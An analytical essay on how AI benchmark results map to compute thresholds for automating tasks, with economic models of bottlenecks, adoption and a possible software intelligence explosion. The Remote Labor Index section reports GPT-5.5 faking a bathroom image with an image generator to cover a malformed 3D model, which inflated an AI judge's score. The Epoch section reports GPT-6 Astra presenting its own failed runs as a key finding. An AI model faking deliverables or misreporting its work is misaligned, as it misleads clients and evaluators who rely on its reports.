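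Success also rose over time. On tasks that take a person 1.5 hours, the best models went from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace, the differences between tasks convert into years:

- A task ten times as long reaches the same success rate about nine months later.
- Legal work, the job family with the lowest success rate (49.8%), is a little over two years behind installation, maintenance and repair, the one with the highest (69.0%).
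- Raising success on a given kind of task from 60% to 95% takes about seven years.

By this measure, when an employer can rely on AI depends much more on how many failures the employer will tolerate than on the task's length or field. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88 to 97% on most of these tasks by 2030. They call this an upper bound because growth in compute may slow.

A flat curve shows that length is a poor guide to difficulty, but tasks of the same length may still differ enormously in difficulty. A 60% success rate on one-hour tasks could mean that AI has a 60% chance on each, or that it always succeeds on 60% of them and always fails on the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a mix of the two patterns. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another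 third and had mixed results on the rest. If office work is similar, a smooth average could hide widely spread thresholds, and a worker whose job consists of a few such tasks could still experience a wave of automation.

The choice of tasks also makes AI's performance look more even than it is across the whole economy. The first screening removed 37% of O\*NET's tasks, including purely physical ones, and GPT-5 then kept only examples that a language model could complete in writing. For example, repair work has the highest success rate, but the test excludes the repairs themselves.

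### Task lengths in different fields

METR usually measures models by their 50% time horizon, the length of task on which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated this horizon for nine existing benchmarks. In software, competition mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, and these were doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen or a web browser, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter.

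Horizons for computer use were about fifty times shorter but were growing about as fast, so the field was only about two years behind. At fifteenfold yearly growth in effective compute, two years is 2.4 orders of magnitude. If more effective compute lengthens horizons, the fiftyfold difference in task length corresponds to about a 250-fold difference in compute. Treating the ratio of two horizons as the ratio of their compute thresholds would therefore understate the difference in compute here, and would overstate it in a field where horizons grow faster than compute.

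Computer use, a weak area for AI in 2025, has since improved considerably. Epoch AI noted that people succeeded on about 73% of simple computer tasks in a benchmark called OSWorld, typically in under two minutes, when the best AI systems managed a little over 40%. On a later version, OSWorld 2.0, OpenAI's newer model scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, according to *GPT-6 Astra*. The two versions are different tests, so the scores do not show that AI has caught up with people.

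Progress was much slower in self-driving, the one physical task in METR's comparison, where the horizon of Tesla's driving software doubled only about every 20 months. At that rate, a hundredfold improvement takes about 11 years, compared with a little over two if the horizon doubles every four months. One company's product is weak evidence about robots in general, but it shows that fields can differ in their rate of progress as well as their current level, in which case the gap between them keeps growing.

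The time horizon is not a useful measure for some work. The length of a video hardly affects how well models answer questions about it, perhaps because a question requires a similar number of steps whether the video lasts a minute or an hour. METR also found that the price of a freelance programming job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 model could do it.

The software measurements also have weaknesses. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique published online, pointed out that only 14 of the original tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which the best models improved during 2025. METR has since added more tasks, but in May 2026 it warned that results above 16 hours are unreliable. The strongest models are now too capable for the test to measure reliably, so it can no longer show how much better AI is at software than at work in other fields.

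METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. Its benchmarks probably miss much of that range, because they hardly test the skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. METR also expects real tasks to be harder than benchmark tasks in the same field.

### Freelance projects and office tasks

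Other benchmarks are designed to represent paid work directly. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared three of them in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Tasks | Average time for a person | Top score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing, from 44 occupations | 1,320 | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 480 | 2 hours | 30% |
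| Remote Labor Index | Freelance design, video, audio and similar projects | 240 | 29 hours | 4% |

The shortest tasks do not have the highest score, partly because the tests are built differently. APEX-Agents revised its tasks to make them harder for AI and filled the file system with irrelevant documents, while GDPval supplies only the files a worker needs. The Remote Labor Index and GDPval are easier to compare because in both, experts judge whether AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The gap between their scores, 4% and 74% respectively, suggests that AI is far better at producing documents than at producing animations or three-dimensional models.

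When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the benchmark of the same name, the best AI agent completed 6 of its 240 projects (2.5%) to a professional standard. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 had completed 38 (15.8%), according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Another Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, scored 8.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The 240 projects were worth $144,000 in total, or an average of $600 each, The Decoder reported.

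Part of the increase came from better test conditions. In the first round, the agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticized their drafts. The Center for AI Safety also set a budget of $150 per project for Fable 5, three times the budget for the other models, because it costs more to run.

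The rise allows a very rough estimate of how much more effective compute AI would need to complete all the projects. At fifteenfold yearly growth, effective compute increases by about 0.8 orders of magnitude in eight months, so AI gained some 17 percentage points per order of magnitude. Along a straight line like GATE's, the other 84% of projects would take five more orders of magnitude, or a little over four years. Measuring the rise from February 2026 instead, when the figure was 4% and conditions had already improved, gives about 3.5 orders of magnitude and three years. Both estimates assume that the hardest projects are no more spread out in the compute they need than the ones AI has already mastered. The data are not enough to confirm this.

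On the Remote Labor Index, AI's success rate was level or slightly higher on projects that had taken professionals longer, whereas Mertens and colleagues found slightly lower success on longer tasks. Current models finish in minutes some digital art and programming work that would take a person hours, but they cannot transcribe music or test a real-time video game by playing it, both of which a skilled person does quickly. These failures come from weaknesses in particular abilities, such as hearing, seeing and reacting in time, and have little to do with staying focused over a long project.

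The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human judges with an AI agent. It had tuned this agent to match human ratings of earlier models, but the agent credited GPT-5.5 with 17.9% of projects, while human judges credited it with 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom design, while its 3D model of the room was crude and malformed. Noticing this requires opening the 3D model in the right application, which is the kind of computer work AI does poorly. An AI judge is therefore likely to miss failures where AI is weak, so tests that rely on one may make AI's ability look more even across tasks than it is.

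### The same models at Epoch AI and in mathematics

Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work. In the version of the test published in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much context as a new employee (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It got one attempt at each task and no human help.

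In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best. On average, their work met 65% of the requirements that Epoch AI sets for its employees. Epoch AI would still have rejected or revised every one of these submissions, and the models may have met mostly the easier requirements, so the result does not mean that AI had automated 65% of the work.

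The mistakes were often errors of judgment. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment that gave the tested models too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily. Both models did better at coding and data analysis, where the instructions were clearer.

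In November, newer versions of both models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, attempted the tasks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 had just set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. But in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that neither model, nor any of four others, met the employee standard on any task. Although GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with Fable 5.2 on the index, it averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points lower than Fable 5.2.

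The same generation of models scores close to the maximum on some of the hardest tests in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of a benchmark run by Epoch AI, and helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, according to OpenAI. In the same month that Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the leading models could not reliably produce a short research report that a small organization would publish.

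The choice of tasks counted somewhat against AI. Epoch AI had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and it now partly automates that step in its daily work. If a test drops each task that AI masters, AI will always fail the remaining ones. The sample also has only 11 tasks, all from one organization whose staff wrote the requirements and graded the results.

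AI may also be close to doing tasks even if it fails all of them. Fable 5.1 averaged 65% in October, and Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% in November. If Epoch AI graded both rounds the same way, the new version closed nearly half of the gap to 100%. The last requirements may be harder than the rest. In early 2026, the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over several parts of his job to AI, and it failed at all of them. One was moving a finished article from Google Docs to a newsletter and a website, and the AI had trouble with the footnotes. In a forecast published by Epoch AI, Ho gave AI a 10% chance of managing this by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

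A broader test of difficult professional work found similarly low scores. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis built a benchmark from 11 valuable fields, including chip design, law, biology and quantitative trading. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reported at the start of November that the best model scored 12%. SemiAnalysis designed the test to be hard for the best models, so the score is weak evidence of how well they would do everyday work in these fields.

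### What success rates leave out

One model's success rate at one moment doesn't show the compute thresholds of the tasks it fails, meaning how much compute each would need. If AI completes 16% of freelance projects, the other 84% might need three times as much effective compute or a million times as much. A failure shows only that the task's threshold, with current methods, is above what the model had.

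The bound also depends on the standard of performance required. In the strategy video game *Slay the Spire*, GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty but 17% at the highest, where the best human players win an estimated 85%. By these results, AI has crossed the threshold for competent play but not for expert play. Reports, drawings and legal briefs can also be held to different standards, so a list of tasks has definite thresholds only if it specifies the standard for each task.

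Compute is also only one of the differences between models. GPT-6 Astra led Epoch AI's index for mathematics with a score of 170, but its 164 for software engineering was below Fable 5.1's 167 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports the same weakness in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first overall on SemiAnalysis's benchmark but was poor at software engineering.

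The model that is ahead in mathematics is not ahead in programming, as it would be if every task had a fixed place on one scale of effective compute. This suggests that developers can move some thresholds relative to others through their choice of data and training. The effect is modest between these models, which are all strong in both fields, but it could be much larger for work that no developer has yet tried to teach a model.

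Mertens and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of compute by comparing models of different sizes. Models with more than 100 billion parameters did better than smaller ones, but their advantage shrank as tasks got longer. Newer models, by contrast, outperformed older ones by about the same amount at every task length. They suggested that long tasks may require extra training in how to combine short ones, which size alone does not provide. However, parameter count is an imperfect measure of training compute, because developers can train two models of the same size on very different amounts of data.

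Most tests also leave out context. The three benchmarks that Brand and Burnham reviewed give AI a single set of instructions, with no chance to ask the client questions and no company policies to keep in mind. METR likewise compares AI with a new hire or an outside contractor, not with someone who knows the project. Leaving out context makes thresholds look lower than they are for real jobs. Poor software and short time limits, as in the first round of the Remote Labor Index, make them look higher. These two errors may not cancel out, and their sizes may differ between kinds of work.

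### How to measure thresholds directly

A study designed to measure compute thresholds would vary compute and hold as much else constant as possible. It could work as follows.

1. A developer trains a series of models with the same methods and mixture of data, each with ten times as much compute as the last.
2. Researchers draw a sample of tasks from the whole economy, in proportion to their economic value, and include physical work and work that depends on a company's files and history.
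3. Every model attempts every task many times, with several different budgets for inference.
4. People who do the job for a living judge the results against a standard fixed in advance, such as being acceptable without edits nine times out of ten.
5. For each task, the researchers plot success against compute and record where the curve crosses that standard.

The repeated attempts would show whether AI has a moderate chance of succeeding at every task or always succeeds at some and fails at others. Training a second series of models with better algorithms would show whether progress lowers all compute thresholds by the same factor or narrows the gap between them. A third series, trained with extra data for a few kinds of work, would show how far data can substitute for compute.

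Finnveden's extrapolation of GPT models' benchmark scores was a simple version of this approach, and Davidson used it to estimate the effective FLOP gap. But it used benchmarks instead of paid work, and covered only a few models from one developer. METR notes that benchmark scores often follow an S-shaped curve as compute increases, so fitting such curves to individual tasks should be feasible.

This would be expensive, especially for the largest models and the human judges. Leading developers are best placed to do it because they already train small models to plan their large ones.

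Even this study would leave the hardest tasks unmeasured. Suppose the models range from 10²³ to 10²⁷ effective FLOP and the largest can do 35 of 100 equally valuable tasks. The researchers could then locate the 20% mark from which Davidson measures the gap, and see how many tasks each tenfold increase added. For the other 65 tasks, they would know only that the threshold is above 10²⁷. Medical researchers face the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Their statistical methods for handling such incomplete records could estimate how many tasks the next increases in compute would add if the pattern holds, but the estimated threshold for the last task would still depend on the assumed shape of the curve. Repeating the study with each larger generation of models would replace that assumption with measurements, one order of magnitude at a time.

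## What happens while some tasks still need people?

A compute threshold is the amount of compute at which AI becomes able to do a task, but the economy changes only when someone uses AI for that task. First, AI has to become cheap enough, employers have to reorganize jobs around it, customers have to accept it, and the law has to allow it. Even after AI has taken over many tasks, the ones that still need people can limit how much the economy gains.

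### From ability to use

A business that wants to save money will use AI for a task once AI costs less than a worker for the same output. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo argues that AI might be able to do any job with enough compute, but that some jobs would need so much that the chips would be more valuable elsewhere. For most tasks, high running costs will probably delay automation only briefly. If AI costs a hundred times as much as a worker, and the price of running it keeps falling five- to tenfold a year, AI becomes cheaper within two to three years.

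Reorganizing jobs may take longer. Davidson cites a 2018 finding by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that most occupations include some tasks suited to machine learning, but few consist entirely of such tasks. Employers usually have to redesign a job before they benefit from the technology.

Laws can stop employers from using AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 could pass the bar exam in 2023, but when the startup DoNotPay planned to have it feed live instructions to a lawyer in court, several state bar associations threatened criminal charges for practicing law without a license. O'Gara gives this example in *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, along with cases where customers want a person. Expensive buildings, for instance, still employ doormen although automatic doors are common.

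Restrepo suspects that the preference for people is weaker than it looks. Someone who now insists on a human therapist might change their mind if an AI system matched the best therapists, had complete information about the patient and was available at any hour. In Restrepo's model, a preference for people therefore only raises the amount of compute AI needs to compete. This assumption is plausible when customers mainly want a result, such as a cure, but less so for professional sports, where the audience comes to watch people.

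All these delays can make automation gradual even if compute thresholds are close together. Suppose that in one economy AI becomes able to do every task in 2030, but employers take from one to 30 years to adopt it. In another, employers adopt AI immediately, but the thresholds are so far apart that AI cannot do the last task until 2060. Statistics on AI use might look the same in both economies. Tests of what AI can do would distinguish them, and so would repealing a legal restriction on AI, which could lead employers to use it for many tasks at once in the first economy but would have no effect in the second until AI improved.

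Delays in adoption can also shorten the transition. Suppose AI becomes able to do 20% of tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2035. If employers take six years to adopt each system, both milestones come six years later and remain five years apart. But if they take six years to adopt the first, limited systems and only two to adopt the later ones, AI does 20% of the work in 2036 and all of it in 2037. Davidson thinks weaker AI probably faces longer delays. Overall, he still expects AI's use to grow more slowly than its abilities, with two exceptions. Competition could shorten delays in strategically important fields, and AI well above human ability might remove the remaining obstacles, so that most of its impact would come suddenly.

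### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

The economy's gain from partial automation depends on how well more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is 0, production needs its inputs in fixed proportions, as a car needs one engine and four wheels. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, so tasks that AI cannot do are bottlenecks that limit output even when the other tasks are done in unlimited amounts.

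A standard formula combines the tasks into total output:

output = (average of *y*ᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here *y*ᵢ is the amount of task *i* that people or machines do. Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes σ two-thirds.

In a simple example, people do all the tasks in an economy and output is 1. AI then automates half of the tasks, and the displaced workers move to the other half, so people do twice as much of each remaining task. If AI does as much of each automated task as people now do of each remaining one, total output doubles. Output rises further as companies run more AI. When AI does four times as much of each task as people do, output is 1.8 times the doubled level, and when it does a hundred times as much, output is 3.3 times that level. This multiple can never exceed 4, so automating half of the tasks here multiplies the original output by between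 two and eight.

For any automated share *x*, the limits are:

- minimum gain = 1/(1 − *x*)
- maximum gain = 1/(1 − *x*)³

The exponent of 3 combines two effects. Moving all the workers into a fraction 1 − *x* of the tasks multiplies output by 1/(1 − *x*). Unlimited AI on the other tasks multiplies it by 1/(1 − *x*) twice more. Because ρ is negative, *y*ᵢ^ρ shrinks to zero for the automated tasks as AI does more of them, so only the fraction 1 − *x* that people do still counts in the average. Raising that fraction to the power 1/ρ, or −2, gives 1/(1 − *x*)². In general, the exponent is 1 − 1/ρ.

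| Share of tasks automated | Workers move, AI keeps pace | Workers move, unlimited AI | Workers cannot move, unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times | 2 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 8 times | 4 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 64 times | 16 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1,000 times | 100 times |

The last column shows the case where displaced workers cannot do any of the remaining tasks. This removes one factor of 1/(1 − *x*) from the output gain, so automating 75% of tasks multiplies output by at most 16 instead of 64. If AI only matches the people it replaces, output doesn't rise, because those people now produce nothing. Davidson assumes in his simulation that workers move to the remaining tasks without delay. He notes that this assumption matters most when AI takes over whole jobs, since someone who loses only part of a job can spend more time on the rest.

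The table also leaves out buildings and equipment. When Davidson includes them, he estimates that unlimited AI doing every cognitive task would raise output only about sixfold until the economy builds more of them. He calls this figure a wild guess.

Each time the share of tasks left to people halves, the minimum gain doubles and the maximum rises eightfold, whether the share falls from 80% to 40% or from 2% to 1%. If compute thresholds are spread evenly, each halving takes half as many orders of magnitude of compute as the one before. With Davidson's gap of four orders of magnitude, cutting the human share from 80% to 40% takes two orders of magnitude more compute, reaching 20% takes one more, and reaching 10% takes another half. Steady growth in compute then produces accelerating growth in output. With Korinek and Suh's endless tail, every halving takes the same proportional increase in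 compute, and this source of acceleration disappears.

In simulations from Erdil and Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), the harder it is to substitute one task for another, the more of the growth comes near the end of automation. Erdil and Besiroglu considered slow automation one of the more compelling reasons to doubt that AI will cause explosive growth, usually defined as world output growing more than 30% a year. But they judged it unlikely to prevent such growth if full automation is possible, because automating the last tasks removes the remaining bottlenecks.

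### Fast growth with some tasks out of reach

Growth can be very fast even if AI never automates the last tasks. In *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, O'Gara put a permanent ceiling on automation in Davidson's simulation. AI automates tasks as usual until it reaches the ceiling, after which no amount of compute lets it automate more.

| Most tasks AI can ever automate | First year of growth at 10% or more | Last such year | Peak yearly growth of world output |
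|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2037 | No end | 85% |
| 99% | 2037 | 2100 | 81% |
| 95% | 2037 | 2084 | 71% |
| 90% | 2038 | 2072 | 60% |
| 80% | 2038 | 2052 | 44% |
| 60% | 2038 | 2048 | 23% |
| 40% | 2044 | 2049 | 12% |
| 20% | Never | – | 6% |

The ceiling on automation matters most in the long run, when the economy can grow only as fast as its slowest-growing task and growth falls back to an ordinary rate. Before then, output can still rise a long way if the ceiling is high. In the simple economy without equipment, automating 90% of tasks allows output to rise up to a thousandfold, which would take almost 40 years at 20% a year. If only 40% of tasks can be automated, output can rise less than fivefold, so the boom is weaker and shorter.

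*GATE* gives similar results. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that its default version can produce growth above 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, although growth above 30% requires AI that can do 50 to 70% of them. They then added three obstacles to the model: developers captured only part of the value of their research, investors were unsure whether AI could ever do more than 30% of tasks, and displaced workers could not move to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year by the time AI could do 40% of tasks.

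Both simulations probably exaggerate the speed, because in them AI starts work almost as soon as it is able to. Potlogea and Ho themselves think it extremely unlikely that the world economy will grow 23% in 2027, which is *GATE*'s default projection. The results are better evidence that a boom can happen while a few tasks remain unautomated than of its timing or size. The economy could change abruptly even if the share of tasks that AI does rises gradually.

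### Why the remaining tasks might hold growth back

Many economists expect much less growth while some tasks still need people. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Growth speeds up substantially only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these "weak links", the tasks that hold back overall output.

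In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) tested this idea on American data. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in several industries and estimate how much of each task machines did in each decade. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They then calculated that if machines had improved as they did but had taken over no more tasks after 1950, growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labor and equipment cannot explain, would have been 87% lower.

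Better machines would have achieved so little because, when machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks get cheaper and make up a smaller share of total costs. For example, a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of income that businesses pay for computers and related technology has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%.

The historical estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If automation proceeded at half the estimated pace, the minimum rate at which machines improved relative to people would fall from 3.6 to 0.1 percentage points a year, and the method could no longer establish that automation caused most of the growth.

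For the future, Jones and Tonetti simulated two cases, in both of which automation also speeds up research.

- If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been at a constant growth rate.
- If machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. It then explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

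In the historical case, the economy grows almost identically for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people keep 3% of them forever. Early growth is therefore as poor a guide to whether the last tasks will be automated as AI's early abilities are.

The results also depend on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, based on studies of how easily machines and labor replace each other, while Davidson guesses two-thirds. If machines do 95% of tasks without limit and displaced workers add nothing elsewhere, output rises to 3.6 times its original level with an elasticity of 0.3, and to 400 times with two-thirds. Jones and Tonetti also calculate that unlimited automation of cognitive work now worth a third of the economy would raise output by less than a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports a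 similar estimate by Jones that output rises by 19% when AI replaces half of all inputs. The same formula gives that result with an elasticity of 0.2.

These low figures cover a single step of automation and leave out what displaced workers could do next. Over time, the pace of automation probably matters more. By Jones and Tonetti's count, the share of tasks left to people has halved about every 40 years since 1950. Davidson calculates that a halving over 40 years adds between 1.7% and about 5% a year to output, which is consistent with ordinary growth. With a gap of four orders of magnitude and effective compute growing fifteenfold a year, the first halving would take less than two years. Output would then grow by at least about 50% a year, before allowing for slow adoption and equipment shortages.

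Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes a similar criticism of a later version of the simulation, in which the fast case reaches 13% growth by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, because it predicts that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. Once people are no longer the weak links, Bayesian Investor argues, shortages of things like energy will limit growth, rather than the difficulty of replacing people. Jones and Tonetti, by contrast, think people will probably spend several more decades rewiring old buildings, running kindergarten classes and calming patients with dementia at night. Much of the dispute is therefore about the spread of thresholds, specifically how much harder physical and personal work is to automate than other work.

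### Does every leftover task matter?

Jones and Tonetti treat every task as essential, but the economy could manage without some of them. Restrepo divides work into two kinds, bottleneck and supplementary. Bottleneck work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or else its value rises without limit. Examples might be producing energy, growing food, delivering goods and advancing science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy keeps growing, and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, design and perhaps academic economics as examples.

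Restrepo assumes that AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute and that the supply of compute keeps growing, and proves that AI must then eventually do all bottleneck work. If only people did some of it, such as repairing power lines, the amount of that work would stay fixed while everything else became abundant. Repairs would become so valuable that it would be worth moving chips and robots to them, however much compute they took. People can keep doing some supplementary work forever, because its value never rises enough to justify the compute. This work does not limit growth, and output eventually grows at the same rate as compute.

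A permanent ceiling on automation would therefore slow growth only if some of the tasks above it were bottlenecks. The work of doormen and professional athletes almost certainly isn't a bottleneck. Judging could be one, although Restrepo lists it as supplementary. An economy a hundred times larger might produce a hundred times as many disputes, and a law that reserved judging for people could then delay a great deal of business. The proof assumes that no law permanently reserves bottleneck work for people. It also applies only to the long run, so it is consistent with several decades of slow growth while compute is still scarce.

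### Why adoption may come in jumps

So far each task has passed from people to AI separately. But real work comes in sequences, and handing results between AI and people takes time. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model a business that can let AI do several consecutive steps, called a chain, with a person checking only the final result. Adding a step to a chain requires no extra check, but it gives AI another chance to make a mistake.

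In a hypothetical example, processing an insurance claim takes five steps: reading the claim, looking up the policy, estimating the damage from photographs, calculating the payment and drafting a letter. A person needs 10 minutes for each step, or 50 minutes in total. Checking AI's work takes 25 minutes, whether it did one step or all five. AI often gets the damage estimate wrong but never fails at the other four steps. When the person finds an error, AI redoes all its steps and the person checks again.

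At first, the insurer gains nothing from AI's ability to do four of the steps reliably. If AI did the first two and the last two, the person would spend 25 minutes on each of two checks and 10 minutes on the estimate, or 60 minutes in total. If AI did only one of these pairs, the person would spend 55 minutes. The insurer could instead give AI the whole claim. If AI's chance of getting the estimate right is *p*, it needs 1/*p* attempts on average, and the person spends an average of 25/*p* minutes checking them.

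| Chance that AI estimates the damage correctly | Checking time if AI does all five steps | Cheapest arrangement | Steps AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 125 minutes | A person does everything | 0 |
| 40% | 63 minutes | A person does everything | 0 |
| 60% | 42 minutes | AI does everything, a person checks | 5 |
| 80% | 31 minutes | AI does everything, a person checks | 5 |
| 100% | 25 minutes | AI does everything, a person checks | 5 |

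AI's reliability improves steadily, but the insurer goes from using it for none of the steps to using it for all five when *p* passes 50%. Even perfect AI would not be worth using for the estimate alone, since checking the estimate takes 25 minutes and a person can make it in 10. The insurer automates this step only because it connects the others.

Demirer and colleagues tested whether businesses use AI this way by combining O\*NET's task lists with ratings of which tasks suit AI and data on how people use Anthropic's models. They used GPT to put each occupation's tasks in order. The steps that AI did tended to be next to each other. Occupations whose suitable steps were scattered used AI less than others with the same share of suitable steps. When similar steps appeared in different occupations, AI was more likely to do the step where it also did the neighboring ones. These comparisons support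 the idea of chains, but they are only indirect evidence that adoption comes in jumps, because they do not follow businesses over time.

Jumps within businesses could still add up to a smooth rise across the economy. An insurer may be waiting for better damage estimates, a hospital for robots, and a law firm for a change in the rules. The economy would jump only if many businesses were waiting for the same thing, such as AI that can use office software reliably.

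Like tasks that need several skills, chains of tasks delay automation and then concentrate it in a short period, even when the chains share no obstacle. If businesses wait until AI can do every step of a process, most processes become ready for automation late and close together. Before then, there is a long period in which AI can do many of the steps but businesses have little reason to use it.

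## What if AI research is automated early?

Automating bookkeeping or laundry speeds up AI progress only through the extra income it brings developers. Automating AI research speeds it up directly, because research produces better algorithms, which add to effective compute and bring AI closer to the thresholds of all other tasks. If research has a low threshold, AI can cross the other thresholds in fewer years, even if they remain just as many orders of magnitude apart. This is the strongest challenge to the idea of a slow transition, because it applies even if the last tasks need vastly more compute than the first.

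In the earlier worked example, the tasks' compute thresholds are spread evenly across ten orders of magnitude and effective compute grows twelvefold (1.08 orders of magnitude) a year, so AI takes 9.3 years to get from the first task to the last. Suppose AI becomes able to do AI research halfway through that range, after five orders of magnitude, and effective compute then grows by 10.8 orders of magnitude a year. Automating the first half of the tasks still takes 4.6 years, but automating the second half takes less than six months.

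A tenfold rise in the total growth rate of effective compute is a strong assumption, because better algorithms do not speed up the construction of chip factories. If only software progress becomes ten times as fast and physical compute keeps growing fourfold a year, effective compute grows by about 5.4 orders of magnitude a year. Automating the second half of the tasks then takes 11 months.

| AI can do AI research after | Tasks left | Time for the rest, no acceleration | Only software ten times as fast | All growth ten times as fast |
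|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 orders of magnitude | 80% | 7.4 years | 18 months | 9 months |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 50% | 4.6 years | 11 months | 6 months |
| 8 orders of magnitude | 20% | 1.9 years | 4 months | 2 months |

In the top row, AI crosses the whole range in about three years. In the bottom row, automation is gradual for more than seven years and abrupt only at the end. A forecast therefore depends heavily on where research falls among the thresholds and how far apart they are.

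### How AI could keep improving its own software

A software intelligence explosion is rapid, self-reinforcing progress that comes from AI improving its own algorithms without much more hardware.

1. A developer has AI that can do AI research, and runs as many copies as its chips allow.
2. The copies find better algorithms, which double software efficiency.
3. The same chips can now run twice as many copies, so the amount of research doubles.
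4. The larger group looks for the next doubling.

Ideas also get harder to find, which works against the loop. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research input, meaning all the research effort so far, doubles once. If *r* is 1, the growing number of AI researchers exactly makes up for the growing difficulty, and progress continues at a steady pace. In general, on fixed hardware:

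time for a doubling of efficiency = time for the previous doubling × 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

| *r* | Each doubling takes, compared with the one before | Ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 20 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 26 months |
| 1 | Equally long | 5 years |
| 0.75 | 1.26 times as long | 17 years |

Ten doublings are about three orders of magnitude. The loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research input yields at least one doubling of software efficiency, and it speeds up only if the yield is higher. If the yield is below one doubling, the arrival of AI researchers still causes a burst of progress, but the burst fades. The formula keeps *r* constant, although *r* would eventually have to fall as algorithms approached physical limits.

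Erdil and Barnett doubt that an explosion will happen, but their argument does not depend on *r*. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they cite earlier estimates for several kinds of software and conclude that an explosion would be about as likely as not if research needed only researchers' effort. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note that takes the possibility of an explosion more seriously, finds the returns "comfortably good enough" if a shortage of compute imposes no hard limit. The two sides disagree mostly about whether research needs more than effort and how soon AI could supply that effort.

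### Is research easier to automate than other work?

Davidson assumed that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In his illustration, 40% of research tasks are automated by the time 20% of tasks in the wider economy are. If both shares rise by 20 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute, the wider economy needs ten times as much compute as research to reach the same share. If effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, research is ahead by only about ten months.

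Erdil and Barnett think research will be automated late. They looked at the 14 tasks that O\*NET lists for medical scientists and judged that AI could do only six, such as writing articles and grant applications, by abstract reasoning alone. Only one of the five most important tasks was among the six. The others involve handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples, using laboratory equipment or directing studies. They had GPT-4.5 classify the tasks of 12 research occupations in a similar way, and again found that much of the work takes physical skill or complex use of a computer. They argue that by the time AI has all these abilities, it will already have automated a large share of ordinary jobs.

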